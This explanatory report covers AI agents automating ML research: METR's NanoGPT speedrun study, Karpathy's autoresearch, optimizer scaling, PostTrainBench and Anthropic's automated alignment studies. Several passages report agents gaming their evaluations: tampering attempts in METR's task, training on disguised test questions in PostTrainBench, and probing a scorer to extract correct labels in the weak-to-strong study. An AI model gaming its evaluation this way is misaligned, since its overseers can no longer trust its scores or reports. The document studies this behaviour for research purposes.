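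METR ran six models on the code of record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 GPUs and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. These are the results for the two best and the two worst:

| Model | Speedup after retesting | Expenditure horizon | Share of the speedup that the maintainer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | about 60% |
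| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | about 50% |
| GPT-5 | none | $0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 | – |

The other two models had horizons of at least $600. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had counted lucky runs as progress, and when METR retested their final code, it was no faster than the starting version.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes from the two best models and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the official code. The accepted changes account for a smaller share of the speedup, because some of the rejected ones had saved a lot of time. For example, GPT-5.5 gained about 0.5% by freezing part of the model once the loss came within 0.001 of the target, which the maintainer rejected as too brittle. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by timing each part of a training step. But he described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with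 knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely by changing the same few settings.

Agents spent roughly 70% to 90% of their money on experiments, whereas the human contributors worked mostly on a single GPU. METR believes a better setup would make the agents cheaper without changing the result much. The arithmetic supports this, because even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5% improvement for free, people would match it for $3,750, so its horizon could be at most $3,750.

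The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The measured speedups don't depend on that estimate, and they amount to only one or two typical human records. METR tested agents working alone, though, so the study doesn't show how much agents help a person who uses them.

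To get even these results, METR had to guard against agents cheating or recalling known improvements. Agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit. It also excluded some earlier runs starting from record 12, in which Opus 4.7 said it would apply known speedrun improvements and then named later records. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none knew of any.

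### Do newer agents change the picture?

Newer agents have shown that recombining and tuning known methods can produce large gains in the speedrun, but they haven't yet invented a method comparable to Muon.

METR's April classification includes four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four came from specialised research systems, and METR rates none of their ideas as deep. One system, Station, found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. The agents' ideas don't look clearly shallower than recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed first or how much guidance people gave the agents.

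In June 2026, Recursive reported that its automated system had cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This 2.8% reduction is equivalent to about $7,000 of human work at METR's rate, and it brings the total speedup since the contest began to about 35 times. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) explains that the company chose benchmarks with clear metrics, fairly little noise and scorers that it could protect against cheating. The result is therefore good evidence about work that can be scored, but Recursive didn't test its system on research without those advantages.

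The AI company Prime Intellect ran its searches on a different track of the contest. Contestants there may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate, and they compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

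The agents could read the public entries, and their best solutions built heavily on methods people had recently submitted. People also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress and sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. One restart led Opus 4.7 to look at new entries and find Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its record. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

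The agents also made mistakes that a careful researcher would avoid. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, so they may have dropped good ideas too early. They tended to add components and rarely tried removing old ones.

Three months later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of that gap, reaching 2,726 steps in almost nine days. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. METR tested neither Fable 5 nor Opus 5, so its horizons probably understate what the strongest agents can do now.

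GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's entries, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet access. The August run was shorter and the setup differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the public entries helped a lot.

Most of the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones got more out of them by running better experiments. They repeated tests that had borderline results and retried ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the recipe. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. This can sometimes get agents past a local optimum.

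Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Results also depend on the test. In a related benchmark by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents had about 2.7 days and no internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

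None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a real limit of the models or the way it set up the contest, in which an agent can make steady progress by tuning known methods.

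## Do gains tuned on small models hold at frontier scale?

Many gains carry over to models several times larger than the one they were tuned on, but some shrink as models grow, and a few important ones get much bigger. These differences don't matter in the speedrun, but they matter to laboratories, which use small models as proxies for one that may cost thousands of times as much to train. A program can score each small test, but a laboratory has to train the large model to find out whether the gain carries over.

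### Tuning a model that you can train only once

The simplest way to choose hyperparameters is a sweep, which means training the same small model many times with different settings and keeping the best ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) swept one setting at a time, holding the others fixed. They kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. In one example, a model trained with AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, had a loss of 3.298 with its initial settings. Lengthening the warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, lowered the loss to 3.282. Halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its weights, lowered it to 3.263.

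Hill-climbing on one setting at a time works well on small models, but it takes too many runs to use directly on a frontier model. Wen and colleagues swept eight settings for AdamW. Trying four alternatives to each would take 32 training runs, and one pass may not be enough. Researchers can't just copy the small model's settings either, because the best values often change with model size.

One solution is to sweep at several sizes and fit a formula to the results. Wen and colleagues found that most settings could stay the same as models grew. With AdamW, four had to change: the learning rate, the warm-up, the batch size and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With Muon, only the learning rate did. They modelled the best value h of each such setting as

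h(N, D) = αN^(−A) D^(−B) + β

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to 12 combinations of N and D. To check the formula, they ran a full AdamW sweep on a model with 1.2 billion weights, more than twice the size of any model used for the fit. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that the sweep found.

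nanochat, Karpathy's software for training small language models, has rules like this built in. The user chooses only the depth, which is the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings. According to nanochat's *Scaling Laws*, the batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.383, so ten times as much text calls for a batch 2.4 times as large. Karpathy added an automatic rule after a mistake. He had tuned a batch of half a million tokens at depth 12 and used it at depth 26, where a million tokens worked better. Correcting the batch size and training for slightly fewer tokens cut the larger model's training time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours.

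Another approach, based on theory, is maximal update parametrization (muP), a set of rules for calculating a wide network's settings from those tuned on a narrow one. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. With eight times as many inputs, eight times as many small weight changes add up, so one training step changes the output about eight times as much. For optimizers such as AdamW, muP cancels this effect by dividing the learning rate of those layers by eight. If 0.008 is the best rate at a width of 512, the rule gives 0.001 at 4,096.

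The basic muP rules cover changes in a model's width, so changes in depth, batch size or length of training need further rules or a fitted formula. muP comes from a series of papers known as tensor programs, which Wen and colleagues call pivotal for choosing hyperparameters with little compute. They say fitted formulas are common practice for large models, and cite papers from DeepSeek and the developers of the Kimi models.

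### Predicting the loss of a larger model

Good settings don't tell a laboratory how good the large model will be. To predict that, researchers fit a scaling law to the losses of smaller models. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss and C is the compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b describe how quickly the rest of the loss falls.

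Suppose that the loss floor E is 1.9, the value used in the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). A run of 10^17 operations reaches a loss of 4.00, and a run of 10^18 operations reaches 3.60. Subtracting the floor leaves a reducible loss of 2.10 for the first run and 1.70 for the second, so ten times the compute multiplied it by 1.70/2.10, or about 0.81. This makes the exponent b about 0.092, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for their own models. A run of 10^22 operations is five factors of ten above the first, so its reducible loss should be 2.10 × 0.81^5, or about 0.73. The predicted loss is 1.9 + 0.73 = 2.63.

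The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the second run had reached 3.58 instead of 3.60, perhaps by luck, the prediction for the large run would be 2.59, which is 0.04 lower. On this curve, an improvement of that size takes almost twice the compute. Real fits use many more than two runs, which averages out some of the noise, though researchers then also have to estimate the floor.

Karpathy sees these predictions as the main reason to train a series of small models. In a note reposted in CFA UK's *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026), he writes that they give a developer confidence, before paying for "the big run", that the extrapolation will work.

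Researchers compare two training methods by fitting such a curve to each. Some changes save the same fraction of compute at every size, while others raise b, which makes the curve steeper, so the saving grows with size. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of change by testing at one small size.

A well-known scaling law has already misled the field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model and the rest on more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate, which is now called the Chinchilla law after their model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced Kaplan's law and traced the disagreement to how the two teams counted the last layer's computation and to two hyperparameter choices, which were how long the warm-up lasted and whether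 the optimizer was retuned at each model size. When they corrected all three, they got the Chinchilla law.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Chinchilla's rule makes training 3.7 times as efficient as Kaplan's at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level they use for 2023. At the sizes Kaplan's team tested, the two rules are about equally efficient, so the flaw in Kaplan's rule would have been very hard to see in a small test. It would also have wasted more compute as runs grew. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, so we can't use the estimate to work out how much money was lost.

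### Karpathy's agent and its 20 changes

In March 2026, Karpathy took an agent's changes to a small model and tried them on a larger one. The agent had worked for two days on a 12-layer nanochat model, in a private version of his autoresearch loop. It made about 700 edits, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), and found about 20 that helped.

Most of the changes corrected settings. The agent changed AdamW's betas, which control how far back the optimizer averages past gradients, and tuned the weight decay schedule, which Karpathy had neglected. It also added regularization, which restrains the size of the weights, to a group of embeddings that had none. Latent Space also lists changes to attention, to the weights' starting values and to scaling factors in the normalization steps.

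Karpathy then trained a 24-layer model with these changes. If its layers are also twice as wide, they hold about eight times as many weights as those of the 12-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. Karpathy writes there that the changes "easily translated from d12 to d24" and cut the record from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The new run also used 8.7 training tokens per weight, down from 9.5. That is about 8% less text, which explains most of the time saved.

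The gain seems larger than the variation between runs. Karpathy had trained the previous record's model seven times, and its CORE score varied enough that three runs missed the 0.2565 target. He trained the new model five times, and its average score of 0.2690 was higher than the best of those seven, even though each new run was shorter. The new model's validation loss, which is less noisy than CORE, was also slightly lower.

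*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Karpathy as writing, "All LLM frontier labs will do this." He predicted that swarms of agents would tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones, while people contribute "on the edges" if they want to. He conceded that the work is much more complex at scale, since his agent edited only 630 lines of code, but he called the remaining work "just engineering".

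The experiment supports that forecast only up to a point, because it showed that a set of changes still helped after one doubling of depth. The nanochat speedrun takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/300 of the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models of 2023. The agent also started from code with several oversights. Frontier laboratories have many people looking for such mistakes, so an agent may find fewer of them there. METR raises a similar doubt about research benchmarks in general, since agents that solve textbook problems well may still be unable to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms.

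A few days earlier, a change of training data had cut nanochat's record time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, which was a larger gain than the agent's 20 changes together. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor named ddudek reported that NVIDIA's ClimbMix worked. Like the agent's gains, this one came from trying something and checking the score, but the idea came from a person.

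Critics on Hacker News saw little new in autoresearch. One argued that Bayesian optimization, an older method that uses past results to choose the next settings to try, would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy agreed that, without more specific instructions, the agent currently defaults to something resembling hyperparameter tuning, but said it can also make any change to the code. In a second round he told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and it cut the time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Some of that gain came from new architecture features, such as a smear gate, that a sweep over settings could not have added. The ideas for these features were borrowed, as were most of the speedrun's own early gains.

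A different objection is that the five-minute trials in the public version of autoresearch can favor changes that speed up learning at first but leave the model stuck at a higher loss later. Another commenter suggested extending the loss curves mathematically and sometimes giving rejected changes a longer run. Both remedies require extra compute, and the first relies on another extrapolation.

### Optimizer speedups that shrank

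Papers on new optimizers had commonly claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found smaller speedups when they retested ten of these optimizers against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning the settings of every optimizer with the same care.

They measured each optimizer's speed by how many tokens of text it needed to reach a given loss. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reached some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would have needed 14 billion, Muon's speedup was 1.4.

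Much of the claimed advantage came from bad tuning of AdamW. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

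With fair tuning, the best speedup was 1.4, and it fell as models grew:

| Weights in the model | Best speedup over AdamW, roughly | Saving on a $100 million run if the speedup held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.4× | $29 million |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | 1.3× | $23 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1.1× | $9 million |

At 1.2 billion weights, the lower loss no longer led to better results on other tests. In the longest runs, AdamW averaged 67.15% over ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. A scaling law the team fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. They didn't train a model of that size, and such forecasts can go wrong, as the Kaplan episode shows.

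The ranking also depended on how long the models trained. Muon was best when models got about 20 tokens per weight, the amount Chinchilla's rule recommends, but optimizers called Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times that amount. Loss curves sometimes crossed more than once during a run, so a researcher who stopped early to save money could have picked the wrong optimizer. Hardware seems to matter too. Another benchmark from the same period ranked Muon below an optimizer called Mars, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that benchmark's smaller batches, which suit experiments on a few GPUs.

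Other researchers dispute the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that optimizers like Muon keep their advantage on larger models if researchers carry the settings over properly. If so, some of the decline came from poor tuning.

The use of Muon for Kimi K2 suggests that the developers expected the optimizer to help, but it doesn't show whether the gains seen on smaller models held. To measure how much Muon saved, they would have had to train the same model again with AdamW.

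### Improvements that grow with scale

Optimizer gains may shrink as models get larger, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains of the past decade probably grew. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

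Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9 on small models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. A laboratory that tests ideas separately and then combines them can therefore overestimate the total gain. Karpathy's loop avoids some of this problem by testing each change on top of those it has already kept.

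The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its lead grew with scale. By contrast, the slope was nearly the same for a modern transformer and one without four of the main refinements since 2017, and the choice between two older optimizers, Adam and SGD, made about the same difference at every size.

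Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives these estimates:

| Change | Times less compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The reconstructed total is about 3,400, which falls short of the earlier figure of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of the total.

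This looks very different from METR's result for the speedrun, where shallow and moderate ideas produced 89% of the log speedup. But the speedrun started from a transformer and kept the model small, so it excluded both of the big changes in the table. A laboratory that judged progress only on small models could miss them too.

The 352 figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights, far fewer than the speedrun's. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, the same weakness Wen's team found in papers on optimizers. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

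The transformer was already well ahead on the smallest models, so a small test would have picked it but badly underestimated its value. Chinchilla's rule is a better example of an improvement that small tests would miss. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might do worse than existing ones on small models and better on large ones, though they don't identify any.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for and found methods that work well on small models.

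The same paper uses a simple model to show what scale-dependent progress would mean for automated research. In the model, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is the training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If agents then raise A to 100, capability stays at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400, compared with 200 under the old algorithms. The paper presents this as an extreme case. In such a case, agents could make great progress on algorithms, but capability wouldn't rise until new data centres provided more compute.

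### Choosing which small results to trust

A laboratory thus has to choose among small-scale results knowing that some gains will fade at larger scale and others will grow. The large run would show which gains hold, but it is usually the biggest expense. Wen and colleagues estimate that pretraining accounted for more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek V3. Measuring one change properly would take two such runs, one with the change and one without, and the laboratory would learn the answer only after spending the money.

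Karpathy's reply is to test in stages. Suppose a laboratory plans a $100 million run and has 1,000 ideas for improving it. It could test them like this, keeping about a tenth of the ideas each time:

| Stage | Cost of one test | Number of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million |
| 2 | $10,000 | 100 | $1 million |
| 3 | $100,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | $1 million | 1 (the survivors combined) | $1 million |

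The programme costs $4 million, or 4% of the planned run, so it pays for itself if the final combination makes training 5% cheaper. Software can run all of it, because each test produces a loss, the rule for promotion can be automatic, and scaling laws and muP can supply the settings at each size. Agents may not need instructions to work this way. Commenters on Hacker News quoted a report of an agent that, without being told to, screened ideas on slower GPUs and then confirmed the winners on faster ones. They doubted that this was original, since the practice is common, but it doesn't have to be original to be useful to a laboratory. However, the agent was changing the hardware, not the size of the model.

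Staged tests are good at catching gains that shrink as models grow. If an optimizer's advantage falls from 1.4 to 1.1 between two stages, researchers can plot the trend and estimate where the advantage might disappear. nanochat similarly accepts only changes that work at every model depth.

Staged tests work less well for ideas that need scale. In the example, the first stage rejects 900 ideas based on $1,000 tests, including any that help only at larger sizes. A laboratory could test a few apparent failures at larger sizes anyway, but it couldn't use the score to choose them. A theoretical reason to expect a steeper scaling curve might help. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

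Changing the training data can also change what the metric measures. When Karpathy switched to ClimbMix, the text he used to measure validation loss changed too, so he could no longer compare the loss with earlier runs and had to rely on the noisier CORE score. The best choice of data can also depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues note that frontier models need ever more text, which may force developers to accept lower-quality material, so a filter that works well for a small model that needs little text may be too strict for a large one.

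Finally, the largest test in the example is still 100 times cheaper than the real run, so someone has to decide whether the trend will continue up to full scale. According to The Decoder, Karpathy thinks researchers at the major laboratories put too much unfounded trust in their own intuition, and he may well be right about tests at small and medium sizes. In principle, an agent could learn to make the full-scale decision too, from records of which gains on small models held up in large runs. But each large run adds only one result for a whole bundle of changes, and even a rich laboratory does few of them.

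## How well do metrics capture post-training and alignment work?

Metrics capture enough of this work for AI agents to make real progress on it, but a model can score well and still fall short of what its developers want. Developers use post-training to make a model useful, honest and reliable. No program can measure those qualities directly, so developers measure stand-ins, such as the share of coding tests a model passes or how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. Post-training has far more metrics than choosing a research direction does, but they track the goal less closely than running time tracks the quality of a kernel. The same is true of alignment work, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend.

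Developers still rely heavily on these scores. According to *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book's post-training course, every training decision in the course is based on benchmark numbers, from the data mix to which version to release. The lecture adds that testing the best models now means repeatedly running tasks that take human experts hours, so the numbers are also getting more expensive.

### Code that passes its tests

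Coding has some of the best metrics in post-training, because a program can run a model's code and check the output. METR's 2025 *Research Update* compared these checks with human review. METR took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. It gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded the code with the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see.

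The agent passed all the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one got the core function wrong.

The tests were somewhat informative. METR estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four solutions that passed. Its average for all 15 is 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the ones that failed. But 26 minutes is still a third of the time a human took to do the whole task. METR thinks this gap between passing the tests and being ready to use may help explain why experienced developers in its earlier experiment worked more slowly when they used AI tools.

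The sample was small, the model is now old, and both projects have unusually high standards. Some of the gap also arises because the scorer checked too little. Programs can check formatting and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, so a broader scorer would have caught some of these faults. METR suggests that language models might grade the rest, but leaves open how well they would do it.

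SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, also grades code with tests from the original human solution. When METR wrote, leading models passed 70% to 75% of its tasks, but METR doubted that they could fully resolve 75% of real requests. In 2026, OpenAI's audits found faulty tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Faulty tests can reject good code or accept bad code, so a benchmark score can be too low or too high.

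### Agents that post-train small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent gets a small base model (one that has only been pretrained), a benchmark to improve, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It must find its own data and write the training code. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, coding, science questions, creative writing, health advice, and function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted command for another program. A language model grades the creative writing and health advice.

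In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's coding. The agent's first attempt, with about 200,000 training examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and measured a score of 28.7%. After one more round of training on 30,000 examples, the final score was 37.3%, up from zero. The fees for the agent's model were $4.62.

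Most agents worked similarly. They nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and spent their effort on the data and the settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage.

The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The abstract of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 27.9% for the best agent. Progress had been fast, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%.

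Much of the early gain, though, was possible without training. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, partly because they put answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few solved examples and dropped the chat format, the average rose to 18.1%. Training by Opus 4.6 therefore added only about five points to what better prompting could achieve. The big exception was function calling, where examples hardly helped but training by Opus 4.6 raised the score from 1.5% to 75.9%.

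Newer agents have come much closer to the developers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports these results, in percent, for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark | Developers' version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Coding | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
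| Science questions | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

The untrained model averages 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the developers' version. Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap in March, but that figure covers all four base models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

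Agents had mixed results on tasks where another model has to judge quality. GPT-5.6 Sol had its worst result on creative writing, but Opus 4.8 did much better on that task and beat the developers on health advice.

These averages favor the agents because an agent trains a separate model for each benchmark, whereas the developers had to build a single model that could handle conversation, reasoning, coding, many languages and safety. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. If that training had made the model worse at conversation or easier to misuse, the score wouldn't have reflected it. On the other hand, the developers used thousands of GPU-hours and the agents only ten. Hugging Face had also trained its SmolLM3-3B specifically for tool use, and an agent still beat it at function calling by 91% to 84%. Agents can therefore do very well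 at improving a single narrow skill, but PostTrainBench doesn't test whether they can balance many skills in one model, which takes up much of a developer's effort.

Some agents also cheated. The rules barred them from training on test questions, and a language model checked each run's code for violations. It flagged five agents a total of 23 times, including 12 flags for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. Opus had labelled some of its training examples as exact copies of test questions, and once disguised copied problems by renaming their functions. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so cheating inflated the averages only when the checker missed it. Rank and colleagues suspect that stronger agents break the rules more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags.

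Other teams have since built tools to raise these scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that give agents more structure, such as a shared record of which data they have tried. RSI-Dojo generates scored post-training tasks in bulk for developers to train agents on. Agents will probably get better at such tasks as a result, but they may not get better at building a balanced model.

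### A single number for an alignment problem

Many alignment researchers expect that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this now, they use a weak model in place of the human supervisor. It labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers want the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

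In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents worked on this problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy when it has only the weak model's help. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that raises S to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points between W and C, so its PGR is 0.75.

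The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000. In the example above, the humans' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

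The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their best score came partly from picking whatever happened to do well on that test. Even so, a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is far too large to be the result of luck alone.

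The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after some retuning. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

A method that had scored 0.78 was less successful on a production model. The method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, partly from whether the strong model agrees. It then corrects the labels, trains on them and repeats the process. When the team used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels. The team suspects that its way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, so the method might still work. The problem appeared only when the method was tested on the larger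 model, as with the optimizer speedups that shrank on larger models.

The agents raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label answers without using either model. In the coding task, they ran the code. They also extracted correct labels from the scorer by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. The agents kept finding new tricks after the team had blocked the old ones. The team concluded that researchers should test agents' ideas on completely new datasets before trusting them.

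Before the agents started, people chose the problem, built datasets that were hard to game, and decided how to score the answers. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, which led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste at all, or just enough variety to select from by score.

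### Ten failures, with several tests for each

Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, made-up claims, social bias, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

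For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, as a fraction. The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

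The scorer also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The scoring therefore includes a little of the balancing that PostTrainBench leaves out.

The leading methods beat the original model on all ten failures, measured by an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly every case, the trained models behaved better under Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another through conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, the gains didn't generalize. Using several different tests therefore seems to make the score a much better guide to behaviour. It doesn't fully solve the problem, though, as two runs of the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

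To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours.

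However, the researchers couldn't see a score or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. The paper doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result shows that many cheap trials beat one careful proposal, not that agents have better ideas than people. That is still useful to know, because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

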